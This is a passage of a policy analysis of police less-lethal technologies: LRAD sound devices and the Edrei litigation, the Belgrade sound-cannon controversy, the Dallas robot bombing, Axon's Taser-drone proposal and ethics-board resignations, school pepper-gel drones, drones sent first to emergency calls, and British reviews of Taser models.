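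US police first used an LRAD against protesters in September 2009, at the G20 summit in Pittsburgh. Karen Piper, an English professor who had gone to watch the protests, said the sound had permanently damaged her hearing. She sued with the ACLU's help, and the city settled in 2012 for $72,000. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the police had used force on her. Other cities could see that using an LRAD might cost them money, but they got no ruling from the case on how they could legally use one.

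### How loud it is

After 2010 the NYPD also had a portable LRAD, the briefcase-sized Model 100X. Its product sheet gives a maximum volume of 136 decibels at one metre. The decibel scale is logarithmic, so every extra 10 decibels means ten times the intensity. Sound that spreads freely from a small source follows the inverse-square law. At three times the distance, it covers nine times the area, so its intensity falls to a ninth. In decibels, the drop between one metre and *r* metres is 20 × log₁₀(*r*). At three metres the drop is 9.5 decibels, which leaves about 126 decibels.

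| Distance from a 100X at full volume | Level by the inverse-square law | Recommended daily limit for workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 136 decibels | 0.2 seconds |
| 3 metres | 126 decibels | 2 seconds |
| 10 metres | 116 decibels | 22 seconds |
| 20 metres | 110 decibels | 90 seconds |

The last column is based on a guideline from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research agency. The guideline allows eight hours a day at 85 decibels and half as long for each additional 3 decibels. It is meant to protect people who work in noise for decades, so a protester who exceeds it once will not necessarily lose any hearing.

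Advice about brief exposure is more relevant to a protest. Katzmann cites a warning from the National Institutes of Health that even short exposure to sounds at or above 110 to 120 decibels can cause hearing loss. According to Kidd, the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association says that sound usually becomes severely painful at 120 decibels and is unsafe for any length of time at 140. A person three metres from a 100X at full volume would therefore probably be in pain and might suffer lasting damage. In its guidelines, the manufacturer warns against using the device within 10 to 20 metres of people. Even at those distances, the calculated level is 110 to 116 decibels, loud enough for the Institutes' warning to apply.

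The inverse-square law can fail close to a large loudspeaker. Waves from different parts of a wide, flat face travel side by side at first, and the sound does not fade steadily until the beam starts to spread. The beam starts to spread at a distance of roughly the square of the face's width divided by four times the wavelength. For a face one metre wide and a tone of 2,500 hertz, that distance is nearly two metres. For a face 35 centimetres wide, about the width of a briefcase, it is only 22 centimetres, so the figures for the 100X should be roughly correct. Katzmann also says that LRADs produce flatter waves that fade less as they travel. If so, people farther away would hear a louder sound than the table predicts.

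The NYPD did test one of its devices, a Model 3300, in 2010. In an empty car park in the Bronx, its Disorder Control Unit measured 110 decibels for the deterrent tone and 102 for speech, both from 320 feet away (about 98 metres). It took no readings closer to the device because it considered that zone a "potential danger area". By the inverse-square law, the tone would have reached 120 decibels at about 100 feet and speech at about 40 feet, or somewhat closer if the beam was still narrow at those distances. Speech from a large LRAD can therefore also be painful.

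Soon after this test, the NYPD bought the 100X, and Katzmann describes no similar test of that model. The 100X was less powerful than the 3300, but one officer could carry it into a crowd. At full volume, it would expose someone ten feet away to about 126 decibels, far more than the NYPD had measured at the edge of the 3300's danger area. Its smaller size made the new model more dangerous in practice, which was a different kind of capability creep from the Taser's.

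The manufacturer responds to warnings about hearing damage by saying that critics assume maximum output. That is a fair objection to the table above, because an operator can turn the volume down, and at 50 metres even full volume comes to about 102 decibels. But the operator can also use the maximum, which the product sheet advertises. Settling the argument would require police to record the volume, distance and duration of each use.

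### What doctors know

*Acoustic Weapons*, by the International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations and Physicians for Human Rights, says there is little medical research on these devices. Some of the literature notes that the military developed them first and that early evaluations of their health effects were biased and sometimes had unclear findings. The ACLU lists reports of hearing loss and of prolonged ringing or pain in the ears, but says there is not enough data for a consensus. It wants police to stop using the devices at protests until there is.

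The gap is less serious than the early lack of research on Tasers. Nobody had studied what an M26's pulses did to a frightened man on cocaine, whereas doctors have decades of evidence on what loud noise does to hearing. They mainly lack data on how much noise a person was exposed to. A doctor who examines a protester with ringing ears rarely knows how loud the sound was where the protester stood or how long it lasted, and often has no earlier hearing test for comparison.

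Protecting the ears helps, though perhaps not enough. Earplugs or hands pressed firmly over the ears cut the sound by 20 to 30 decibels, according to *Acoustic Weapons*. That would reduce 126 decibels to between 106, which the workplace guideline allows for about four minutes, and 96, which it allows for about 38. But people need to know the tone is coming to protect their ears in time, and police officers standing near the device are exposed too.

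### The argument that sound is not force

On 3 December 2014 a grand jury declined to indict the New York officer who had put Eric Garner, an unarmed Black man, in a fatal chokehold. Protesters marched through Manhattan the next night. After one in the morning, police made several arrests at 57th Street and Madison Avenue while a crowd watched and took photographs. Some people heard what sounded like a bottle breaking. Officers then used pepper spray without warning, and seconds later Lieutenant John Maguire and Officer Mike Poletto switched on the deterrent tone of a 100X.

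For about three minutes, the two officers walked along a block of 57th Street, alternating the tone with orders to stay on the sidewalk. They sounded it 15 to 20 times, according to Kidd, and were sometimes less than ten feet behind people who were already leaving. The control panel carried a warning not to enter the beam within 10 metres (about 33 feet) during continuous operation. Six people, several of them journalists, later sued over injuries that included migraines, vertigo and ringing in the ears. A doctor told one of them that the pressure of the sound had pushed a bone in his ear inwards and damaged a nerve. His hearing improved with steroids.

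The case, usually called *Edrei v. Maguire*, reached the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit before either side had presented evidence, so the judges had to accept the protesters' account as true and decide whether the officers still had qualified immunity. The city's lawyers argued that no court had held the use of an acoustic device unconstitutional. They also argued that an LRAD works only by sound and that sound is not an instrument of force, so a reasonable officer would not have thought the limits on force applied.

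Katzmann, writing for the court in June 2018, answered that the lawyers were looking at how the device delivers its effect instead of at the effect itself. Pepper spray works by a chemical reaction rather than a blow, but the court had already called it a significant degree of force because it is painful and incapacitating. The deterrent tone had the same effects. The NYPD wrote in its report on the 2010 test that the tone could "cause pain/hearing damage" to repel people. As for the lack of earlier cases, the same court had ruled on stun grenades a few months before the protest and had told officers to apply common sense to new weapons, including "sound guns".

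The city also argued that an LRAD is not like pepper spray because a good loudspeaker can help police avoid force. Katzmann replied that an officer can also direct traffic with a riot stick, and that having two functions is a reason to judge how the officer used the device and what effect it had. Under this reasoning, a product's label cannot determine whether an officer used force, though it may determine whether anyone examines the product before purchase.

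The ruling held only that deliberately using an LRAD in a way capable of causing serious injury, merely to move non-violent protesters onto the sidewalk, broke law that was already clear in 2014. Katzmann was confident that the device could be valuable after careful study and proper training, and thought police might lawfully use one to order, or perhaps compel, a crowd to disperse. The officers might also regain their immunity once the evidence was gathered, for example by showing that they had never seen the 2010 report. This gives departments an awkward incentive, because officers who are not told about a danger may be harder to sue.

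In May 2019 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal by the officers, who argued that no earlier case had addressed "whether and when sound constitutes force" (SCOTUSblog, *Maguire v. Edrei*). The city settled in April 2021 for $748,000, of which $650,000 went to the lawyers and $98,000 to the five remaining plaintiffs, according to an announcement made on the plaintiffs' behalf (Cohen 2021, *Edrei LRAD Press Release*).

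The settlement terms, listed in Cohen's *Edrei v. NYC LRAD Litigation Settlement* (2021), amount to the force policy that the NYPD had lacked. The department had to ban the deterrent tone completely and specify who may operate an LRAD and who may authorise its use. Operators must follow the manufacturer's guidelines and federal workplace safety rules, and make "reasonable efforts" to keep a safe distance from everyone in the beam. They must also log the time and place of each use under the keyword "LRAD", in records that the public can normally request.

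Officers can still make announcements, and since speech from the 3300 was only 8 decibels quieter than the tone, the rule on distance may matter almost as much as the ban. The log is perhaps the most useful term for people outside the department, because it creates a count of uses, which the United States still lacks for Tasers. But the settlement provides for no continuing court supervision (Duffield, 2021), and it binds only New York. A city spokeswoman said the NYPD had "voluntarily agreed" to drop the tone, according to Police Magazine's *NYPD Agrees to Limit Use of LRAD Systems During Protests* (2021). The department agreed after five years of litigation, nearly 17 years after buying its first LRADs.

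### Belgrade, March 2025

Genasys says LRADs are in service in more than 100 countries. The best-known recent dispute is about whether anyone used such a device. On 15 March 2025, a huge crowd in Belgrade protested against Serbia's government. During a 15-minute silence for people killed when a station canopy collapsed in Novi Sad, protesters along a central street suddenly rushed to the sides. Some later described a powerful noise like a speeding car, galloping horses or a descending plane. Officials soon acknowledged that the police owned LRADs but denied that they had used one.

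In September 2026 Belgrade's Higher Public Prosecutor's Office concluded that nobody had used an LRAD or anything similar. *Tužilaštvo* (2026), a BBC Serbian report republished by the Bosnian newspaper Oslobođenje, gives its reasoning. Prosecutors blamed a chain reaction of panic, which they said began when student stewards took off their vests and ran towards the buildings. They also said that unknown people had added a roar to recordings, and that an otherwise identical video contained only whistles and crowd noise. More than 150 people had complained, and 113 had supplied medical reports. The prosecutors attributed their symptoms to the ordinary effects of large gatherings, and said they would prosecute those who had deliberately spread the story.

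Part of this reasoning is weak. The prosecutors argued that a real sound cannon would have affected everyone present, but an LRAD's beam is narrow, so many people would have been outside it. They also relied on denials from the security agency, the defence and interior ministries, and Genasys. The agency and ministries were denying their own involvement, and Genasys had a commercial interest in the answer.

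Some acoustic evidence supports the prosecutors, however. The noise that witnesses described does not resemble an LRAD's shrill tone. An operator could have used one to play a recording of a deep roar, but low-pitched sound spreads widely, so more people and more phones should have picked it up. In *Saradnik Earshot-a*, Teodorović interviewed an associate of Earshot, a group that investigates audio evidence, about why the sound was hard to record. The associate offered prosecutors testimony from 3,000 people. So many similar accounts are good evidence that something frightened the crowd, but they do not show which device was used, if any.

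Serbia's governing party lost power in the election of 25 October 2026. Two weeks later, a commission of the Supreme Public Prosecutor's Office reported that the Belgrade prosecutors had set out to "formalise a decision made in advance". According to Oslobođenje's *'Brojni propusti' u istrazi slučaja 'zvučni top'* (2026), the commission was particularly unconvinced by letters from police commanders denying that anyone had used the device. The letters were all very short, dated 17 March 2025 and strikingly uniform in wording, and none made clear how the commanders knew. *Šta je Komisija otkrila o "zvučnom topu"* (2026) reports that the commission also found that prosecutors had asked the security agency to run checks on 154 people who had given statements about the weapon.

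The Belgrade office rejects the findings and asks whether the report is a way of settling scores. Even if the commission's criticisms of the investigation are right, they do not establish that police used an LRAD, because a biased inquiry may still have reached the right answer.

International bodies have not settled the matter either. In April 2025 the European Court of Human Rights told Serbia to prevent the use of sonic weapons at future protests, but took no position on whether anyone had used one in March, according to Oslobođenje's *NVO o 'zvučnom topu': Opasan potez tužilaštva na početku izborne kampanje* (2026). The UN's human rights chief offered to send a fact-finding mission that year. Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Visoki komesar UN saopštio da nije dobio odgovor vlasti u Srbiji* reports that the government had not replied by June 2026. The European Court has given Serbia a deadline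 of 15 January 2027 in the case, according to *Srbija dobila rok od ESLJP do 15. januara za slučaj 'zvučni top'* (2026).

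## Robots and drones: from remote handling to remote force

Police first acquired robots to keep their officers away from bombs. The machines appeared in Northern Ireland in the 1970s, according to WGBH (2016), and police forces adopted them after the military did. Between 2006 and 2014 the US Defense Department passed 479 bomb-disposal robots to police agencies, as James (2016) reports in *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, a briefing for Congress. Unlike an LRAD, which can emit a painful tone, these robots had no built-in means of hurting anyone, but their arms could carry a bomb towards people as well as away from them. US soldiers in Iraq had already taped explosives to similar machines.

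### Dallas, July 2016

On the night of 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, opened fire on police officers at a protest in Dallas, killing five and wounding several more. Officers cornered him on the second floor of a community college, where a 44-foot hallway separated him from the negotiators. CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* (2016) describes a 45-minute gun battle and then two hours of negotiation, during which Johnson laughed, sang, asked how many officers he had hit and said that police would eventually find explosives.

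Police chief David Brown told his SWAT team to find a way to stop Johnson without putting more officers in the line of fire. They found one in 15 to 20 minutes. They attached about a pound of C-4, a plastic explosive, to the department's bomb-disposal robot, a remote-controlled Remotec Andros Mark V-A1, and Brown approved the plan. According to iNFOnews.ca, SWAT officers later said they had told Johnson that the robot was bringing him a phone. The operator drove the robot up to a brick wall that Johnson was behind, and the police set off the charge. The blast killed him and slightly damaged the robot's arm.

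No American police force had deliberately killed anyone with a robot before. The manufacturers that The Intercept (2016) interviewed had never heard of anyone using one of their machines as a lethal weapon.

The Dallas police had no rules for using a bomb-carrying robot against a suspect, as their officers had done. Gawker's *The Dallas Police Department Was Completely Winging It* reports that the department searched for guidelines at a reporter's request and found none, although its policy on force had three pages on pepper spray and pepper balls and four on Tasers. Chicago's police had no such rules either. The Dallas training material on the robot was seven slides from April 2003, none of which suggested using it as a weapon, according to MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot*.

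The manufacturer had considered arming its robots, though not with C-4. CNN found mounts for a modified shotgun, a gas dispenser and grenade launchers among the accessories on the company's website. This supports Kornweitz's argument that makers design such products for reuse.

Accounts differ on how Dallas got the robot. Brown said the department bought it in 2008 for $151,000. MuckRock reports that it came through the military surplus programme, and found social media posts suggesting it arrived only two months before the killing. A purchase would have given the city a chance to ask what the robot was for, but the department could truthfully have answered that it was for bomb disposal.

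### Does distance change the law?

The killing did lead to one outside examination, by a grand jury, which must review every police shooting in Dallas County. In January 2018 the jurors declined to charge the officers, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. But a grand jury decides only whether anyone should stand trial, not whether police should have this method or under what rules. Officials also cited the investigation when they refused news organisations' requests for the surveillance video and the transcripts of the negotiations.

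The legal case for the police is strong. Ezekiel Edwards of the ACLU told Gawker that once deadly force is lawful, it makes no sense to insist that an officer use it in person. Charles Key, a founding member of Baltimore's first SWAT team, thought that any team sent in after Johnson would probably have lost members. A police sniper also kills from a distance, and few people see that as a separate legal problem.

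Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, thinks existing law fits robots badly. Under *Graham v. Connor*, judges make allowance for officers who must make split-second decisions and may fear for their lives. In *Policing Police Robots*, Joh (2016) points out that a machine feels no fear, and this allowance makes less sense when no officer is in danger. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington goes further, arguing in Michigan Public's *San Francisco considers allowing law enforcement robots to use lethal force* that when police send in a robot, they have no reason to kill because nobody is at risk.

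Calo's argument is too strong for Dallas. The law allows officers to use deadly force to protect other people as well as themselves, and Johnson had a rifle and was talking about bombs. The argument applies better to Phil Grenon, whom Vermont police shot after finding him alone in his shower with two knives. Police could have used a robot to watch the bathroom all night. Paul Scharre, who helped write the US military's policy on autonomous weapons, adds that a robot could carry a less-lethal weapon, so police need not choose between killing a suspect and risking an officer.

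Nobody knows whether distance makes officers more willing to use force. An operator who is safe can wait, and may make a calmer decision. But an operator who sees the suspect only on a screen may feel detached, and a team that shares a decision may feel less responsible for it. In *Regulating Police Robots*, Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari (2023) describe both possibilities and call for more research. Their evidence on detachment comes from military drone crews, because police have used force through robots too rarely to provide such evidence.

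Police use robots to talk to people who have barricaded themselves in, and the story about the phone may also make the next person doubt that police have sent the robot to talk.

### Gas, breaching charges and a rare kind of killing

Edwards feared that police would come to use robots as freely as Tasers. This has not happened with lethal robots. Har and Lauer's *Police can now legally use killer robots* (2022) named no second killing by a police robot in the six years after Dallas, even though San Francisco and Oakland were by then debating whether to permit lethal robots. In 2023, the *Dallas Observer*'s *7 Years After the July 7 Police Attacks in Dallas* found that the method had not spread, but that the Dallas police were keeping it as an option.

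Cost is one reason the practice has not spread, since two nearby cities had robots priced at $160,000 to $280,000. Mark Lomax, a former head of the National Tactical Officers Association, told Har and Lauer that bombs also damage buildings and can hurt bystanders. Few standoffs resemble the one in Dallas. So a new use does not always spread once police have tried it. Unlike the Taser, a robot with a bomb is too expensive and unwieldy to use every day.

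Less drastic uses are more common. James notes that police had equipped robots to deliver tear gas and smoke or flash grenades before 2016. In 2016, sheriff's deputies in Los Angeles County used a robot to take a gun away from a barricaded man.

Police in Maine have used robots to deliver explosives at least twice, both times to break into a building. In June 2018, in the town of Dixmont, they meant to knock down an outside wall, but the charge brought down the roof. Police then shot the man inside twice. He survived and sued over the explosives, and the state settled. In April 2020, a smaller charge blew the door off a house, and police killed the man who came out firing.

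The official report on the 2020 death covered only the gunfire, which Maine had a well-established procedure for examining, and not the officers' use of a robot. More than four years after the Dixmont case, the state attorney general's office had still not finished reviewing the police tactics there, including the use of a robot and an explosive.

### Who does what in a use of force

A use of force can involve six steps: finding a person, following them, aiming, deciding, firing and recording. The table shows who or what performs each step with four tools. The third tool is a drone that police launch from a rooftop or fixed docking station to answer emergency calls. The fourth is an imaginary tool that Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, described in a 2019 book, in a story about a shooting at a daycare centre. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) summarises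 the story.

| Step | Handheld Taser | Dallas robot | Dock-launched drone | Taser drone in Smith's story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Officer | Officers | Caller gives the place, operator searches by camera | Software hears gunshots, launches the drone and looks for muzzle flashes |
| Following | Officer | Operator, by camera | Operator, while the drone steadies itself | Probably shared between software and operator |
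| Aiming | Officer, with a laser dot | Operator positions the charge | Camera only | Probably operator, perhaps with help from software |
| Deciding | Officer | Police chief | No weapon | Police, remotely |
| Firing | Officer starts the shock, a circuit times it | Police, remotely | No weapon | Police, remotely |
| Recording | Weapon logs each trigger pull | Camera relays pictures, officers write reports | Drone streams video | Probably the drone's camera |

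Remote control does not make a weapon autonomous. The Dallas robot carried an explosive down a hallway, and people did everything else. A handheld Taser is more automated in one respect, because it times the shock automatically.

There are many stages between full remote control and full autonomy. Isaacs and colleagues describe robots that a person steers but that avoid collisions by themselves, robots that travel alone to a place the operator has chosen, and robots that patrol unsupervised. One machine may do all of these at different times. The Knightscope K5, which New York's police announced for Times Square, can patrol by itself, but it is a camera platform and does not use force. The Dallas robot was used for force but had no autonomy.

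Requiring a person to make the decision may also provide less control than it seems to. In Smith's story, everything from the first gunshot to the electric shock can happen within two seconds. By then the software has determined where the drone looks and what counts as a muzzle flash, so the officer has little time to do anything except agree. Joh similarly argues that, with more advanced systems, human approval is worth little if the person cannot tell how the machine reached its conclusion.

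### Would autonomy trigger a review?

Suppose a company fits a gas-powered Taser to a wheeled robot that an officer controls. A year later, the company updates the software so the robot can fire without the officer's approval. This would be a far bigger change than the 2004 update that gave the Taser X26 more pulses per shock, but it is hard to find anyone in the United States who would have to examine it.

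Federal firearms law would not apply before or after the update, because the update would not change the propellant. Isaacs and colleagues found very little law on police ground robots in 2023, apart from bills in New York, California and Rhode Island. A city council might review the original purchase, though it might not see even that, and it would have no particular reason to review new software. New York's police used money from seized property to acquire their K5 and a four-legged robot without the council's authorisation. Judges could consider what the robot did only after it had hurt someone.

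Drones face stricter rules. A 2018 federal law forbids arming a drone with a dangerous weapon without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). By 2023, seven states also had rules on armed drones: Illinois, Kentucky, Maine, Minnesota, North Dakota, Utah and Virginia. The state rules vary in strictness; North Dakota's, for example, bans only lethal weapons, so it does not prohibit Tasers.

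These rules apply because of the weapon, whether a person or a program fires it. That is a sensible basis for regulation, since the weapon is much more closely tied to the danger than a Taser's propellant is. But once the authorities had approved a drone's weapon, the drone could later gain autonomy without a second review, unless the approval set limits. The US military has a policy specifically on autonomous weapons, but it does not bind the police.

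Limits on the autonomy of police weapons have mostly been promises. In 2007 the robot maker iRobot formed an alliance with Taser International to put a Taser on its PackBot robot. An iRobot vice president said there was no way the company would let the robot use force on its own. Joh observes that this was a policy choice, not one dictated by the technology, so the company could have changed its mind.

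### Axon's Taser drone

In 2021 Axon, formerly Taser International, told its AI Ethics Board about its plan for a Taser that police could mount on drones and robots. The board consisted of 12 outside advisers, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. It had already persuaded the company to keep facial recognition off its body cameras. Barry Friedman, who chaired the board and co-wrote *Regulating Police Robots*, told The Record that arming drones was a frontier and that the board had to ask whether it should be crossed.

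The board spent more than a year on the question. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes how the board immediately ruled out some uses, including crowd control at protests and border patrols. It then concentrated on the use it found most persuasive, against an armed person whom officers could not safely approach. Officers in that position often used their guns because Tasers at the time reached 25 feet at most, and a drone could carry a Taser closer.

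Members first designed a trial with every safeguard they thought necessary. The drone would never fire autonomously, and a lock would prevent it from firing until a supervisor confirmed that the shot was lawful and within policy. Independent auditors would check any software that helped to aim. Officers would have to be at the scene, normally with both the drone and the suspect in sight. Elected representatives would have to approve the programme, and Axon could disable the drones of a police force that misused them.

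The board then voted 8–4 against even this trial. All the members took the potential benefit seriously, since American police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year. The report lists the arguments against the drones: officers might misuse them as some had misused handheld Tasers, force might become more frequent, operators might feel detached from the people on their screens, and the public might react badly.

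Less than three weeks later Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones anyway, for a purpose the board had never considered. On 24 May 2022 a gunman had murdered 19 children and two teachers at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Smith proposed installing the drones in schools, where they would work like fire sprinklers. Friedman said he had begged Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board. Nine of the 12 members resigned, writing in their *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner".

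Axon paused the project within days. Smith said the announcement had been meant to "initiate a conversation", according to Techdirt's *Company That Turned 'Excited Delirium' Into A Thing* (2022). The board could not stop a product, so it acted as an adviser rather than a reviewer. Its members got the project paused only by resigning publicly, which they could do only once.

In January 2023 Axon was still promoting armed drones at its own conference, according to Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*. It had replaced the board with a new council, led by an Axon executive vice president, that advised on a limited number of products each year. In April 2023 the company called less-lethal robots an "early concept". That July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of small drones and ground robots. Sky-Hero sells what it calls a sound distraction system, which fires a salvo of five bangs at 165 decibels,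 compared with about 140 for a handgun shot. The name is as mild as "acoustic hailing device", but the sound is far louder than any LRAD tone that New York's police used.

Axon reported that it had shipped no Taser drones and promised never to build lethal ones. In September 2023 its spokesman told The Markup that it had no such product for sale and was still exploring the idea.

The company's best argument is that the drone could save lives. Using The Washington Post's records of fatal police shootings, it estimated that officers could probably have used a less-lethal drone in 57% of them. It did not share the analysis, and a Taser does not always stop the person it is used on. In the big-city records that Gilbert and colleagues collected, officers rated handheld Tasers effective between 55% and 80% of the time. If a drone's Taser did equally well, it would have worked in 31% to 46% of the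 fatal shootings. That would still save more than 300 lives a year, if a drone was always there in time and could hit a moving person as reliably as an officer can.

A drone cannot handcuff people after shocking them, so its operator might have to give the long shocks that Kunz and colleagues have begun to study. The ethics board's rule that officers must be at the scene would have reduced this problem, but not for a drone alone in a school with a gunman.

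### Pepper gel in schools

Another company, Mithril Defense, has since put armed drones in schools, using pepper gel instead of electricity. Its Campus Guardian Angel drones flash strobe lights, sound sirens and spray the gel to distract a gunman until police arrive. At least nine American schools were getting the system in July 2026, according to ABC11's *Some schools installing pepper-spraying drones to help stop active school shooters* (2026). The schools are in three states, according to CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* (2026). Tyson (2026) reports in *Three US states to deploy 60mph drones armed with pepper spray* that the drones can fly at 60 miles an hour, smash windows and ram an attacker.

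Remote pilots control the drones. At Deltona High School in Florida, the company aims to reach an attacker within 15 seconds, according to *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026). A drone at top speed would cover a quarter of a mile in that time, so the goal is believable even at a much slower speed indoors, as long as someone raises the alarm and a pilot responds at once. Many school shootings end within minutes, so a distraction that early could save children.

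Nine schools are too few to show whether the system would work. Attacks are so rare at any one school that these drones may go decades without being used against a gunman, and until then the evidence will come from drills. Fights and intruders are much more common, and a school that has paid for the system may be tempted to use it on them. Rules for such uses would be more useful if they were written before the first incident.

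The federal ban on armed drones may not apply to this system. The law defines a dangerous weapon as one readily capable of causing death or serious injury, which pepper gel usually is not, and the FAA does not regulate flights inside buildings. Ramming is harder to classify, because a drone that hits someone at speed is dangerous even if it carries no weapon.

### Cameras that arrive first

Most police drones carry cameras and no weapons. In 2018 the police in Chula Vista, California, began launching drones from the roof of their headquarters to answer emergency calls, a practice called "drone as first responder". By 2023 the drones had answered more than 16,000 calls. They reached the most serious ones in 3.9 minutes on average, compared with 6.3 for officers on the ground. Operators handled nearly a quarter of the calls without sending an officer. On one call about a man waving a gun, the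 operator saw that the gun was a cigarette lighter and told the officers before they arrived.

Police drones can reduce the use of force, since officers who know that a man is unarmed are less likely to shoot him. The main objection is to surveillance. A drone on its way to a call films the streets and gardens beneath it. Of the 20 states with laws on police drones in 2023, only two had addressed facial recognition. Chula Vista held public meetings before it began and publishes its flights, but Isaacs and colleagues consider this openness exceptional. In Asheville, North Carolina, the police started a similar programme with no clear opportunity for the public to comment.

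The practice is spreading. By 2023, 225 agencies had federal permission to fly drones beyond the operator's sight, which they need to answer calls across a city. In September 2026 the police in Oceanside, California, announced two more drones after a trial that halved response times for the most urgent calls, according to Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026). Axon claims reductions of up to 65%, according to Roebuck's *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police* (2026), but that is a best case, and Chula Vista's figures for serious calls work out at 38%. In both cases the drone only gets a camera to the scene sooner, which can inform officers but cannot give first aid or stop a fight.

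On 5 November 2026 Axon announced that it would invest another $1.2 billion in Skydio, an American drone maker. The deal adds about 20% to Axon's stake and makes it the only distributor of Skydio's drones to police and other public safety agencies in the United States and Canada, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026). The companies expect to complete the transactions in late 2026 and early 2027.

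Because distribution is exclusive, a department that wants a Skydio drone will have to deal with the company that probably already supplies its Tasers. A city that specifies Skydio's features may find only one eligible seller, much as ICE did with its shock gloves.

The deal concerns drones for answering calls and is not evidence that Axon intends to arm them. It does bring the company closer to having the parts of an armed system. Drones that fly to an emergency, keep a person in view and record what happens already do much of the finding, following and recording in Smith's story. If thousands of them were in service, adding a Taser would seem like a minor change. But the change would be visible, and it would conflict with the federal ban, whereas increases in the Taser's charge never conflicted with any law.

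## Places where review took place

British police carry the same Tasers as American police, but a committee of medical and scientific advisers to the Defence Scientific Advisory Council reported on the M26 Taser before any British force began using it. DOMILL (2002), the committee's first statement on the M26, describes the committee's job as giving ministers independent statements on particular less-lethal weapons, judged together with the guidance that officers would follow. Britain's example shows that the Taser could be reviewed before police used it, though it is harder to say how much difference the review made.

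### Britain: a statement for every model

The first approval was not especially strict. Some studies of the M26 were unfinished, but the committee did not think ministers had to wait for them before considering a trial (DOMILL, 2004). The Home Secretary authorised the weapon in 2003, at first only for incidents where police had authority to use firearms.

The committee also reviewed later changes. When the X26 arrived, DOMILL's *Statement on the comparative medical implications of use of the X26 Taser* (2005) compared its risks with those of the M26. In 2007 the government wanted to let officers in ten forces use Tasers at incidents where nobody had authorised firearms, and the committee examined this new use even though the weapon was the same. According to Statewatch's *UK*, the committee warned that police would shock more people, causing more minor injuries each year and a greater, though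 still low, chance of a serious one. It was particularly concerned about children.

The Home Secretary approved the trial anyway, and DOMILL's *Statement on a review of the first year of operational use* (2008) followed up on it. The warning did not stop the wider use, but it meant the minister had to decide knowing the likely consequences. In the United States, the same function creep happened one department at a time, and nobody had to make a national decision about it.

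The committee's best-known warning took much longer. Northern Ireland's policing minister asked about the risks to children and vulnerable adults in 2007, and the committee endorsed its answer in April 2011. It updated that answer as DOMILL's *Statement on the Medical Implications of Use of the Taser X26* (2012). By then a prototype Taser had taken over the rhythm of a volunteer's heart in the 2009 test. The committee did not know the prototype's electrical characteristics. Without human evidence to the contrary, it judged it prudent to assume that the X26 and M26 could do the same, especially to children and thin adults, whose hearts lie closer to the darts.

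Two consultant cardiologists advised the committee that five seconds of capture would probably do little harm to a healthy young person but could be dangerous for someone with heart disease or cocaine in their blood. The committee suggested that officers avoid the chest over the heart where they could, but still judged the overall risk of serious injury to be low.

The manufacturer had told police to avoid the chest in September 2009, so DOMILL, the independent committee, was about a year and a half behind the company. DOMILL also found that nobody in Britain routinely checked whether individual Tasers were delivering the output they should. It received little medical information about people who went straight to hospital after a shock, who were likely to include the most serious cases. It especially needed those records because it judged the Taser partly by its low rate of reported injuries.

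### The newest Tasers

The committee's successor, SACMILL, considered the TASER 7 in 2020. Government scientists tested the weapon's mechanics and found that its darts carried about twice the energy of earlier ones. They also ran a trial in which experienced officers aimed at a horizontal target without the laser. With the close-range cartridge, 58% of the shots missed, compared with 3% for the X2 and 8% for the X26. The electrical output matters most for the heart, but the pandemic had delayed a Canadian laboratory's test of it. In its *Statement on the Medical Implications of the TASER 7* (2020), SACMILL therefore had to rely on Axon's figures, as an American buyer would, and promised to revisit them. The government authorised the weapon the same year.

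The review of the TASER 10 was much more thorough. PA Consulting arranged independent tests for the Home Office. The College of Policing, which sets police training, ran trials with officers. SACMILL reports that the tests confirmed the weapon's electrical output, about 70 microcoulombs per pulse, at the resistance Axon considers typical of a human body. Axon says the weapon adjusts the charge between 52 and 95 microcoulombs as the resistance changes.

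The TASER 10 can fire ten separate probes, and the committee wanted to know whether current could pass through someone between more than one pair of probes at once. Axon's documents were confusing. Its manual said that the weapon would energise "up to four connections at one time". *Additional testing of the TASER 10* (2025), by the government's defence laboratory, Dstl, describes how testers fired the probes one after another into conductive targets and recorded every pulse. Each pulse passed between only two probes, although the pair could change from one pulse to the next. Ministers delayed their decision until the committee's extra tests were finished.

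Faults found in the officers' first trial also led Axon to revise the handle and its built-in software. The College then ran a second trial and, after more changes, a third. The faults became less frequent but did not disappear. SACMILL agreed with the College that the results might not hold for later versions of the handle or software, which is a serious limitation for a weapon that receives regular updates.

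One worrying finding came from a study that Axon paid for, in which volunteers received eight seconds of current. Of 22 people with at least two probes in the back, five stopped breathing for the whole eight seconds, and two participants in the study fainted at the end. The committee advised officers to stop the shock as soon as it had worked, and asked the government to monitor the weapon for at least a year. It also recommended more emphasis on aiming at the thighs, because the faster probes could cause deeper wounds.

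Sarah Jones, the policing minister, approved the TASER 10 on 2 October 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Jones (2025) wrote that independent testing had "produced no concerns". That description was too positive, because the technical tests had recorded some of the same kinds of fault as the officers' trials. She mentioned the risk of deeper wounds but not the volunteers who stopped breathing.

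Axon had meanwhile redesigned the dart, replacing its single barb with several. Such a small change would pass unnoticed in the United States, but the Home Office had it tested. PA Consulting's *Technical Testing Results Spear Comparison* describes 34 shots with each design into material that imitates very vulnerable skin. The new dart went in 4.1 millimetres (about 20%) deeper on average. The body of the probe behind the dart entered the material in 47% of shots with the new design and in none with the old one.

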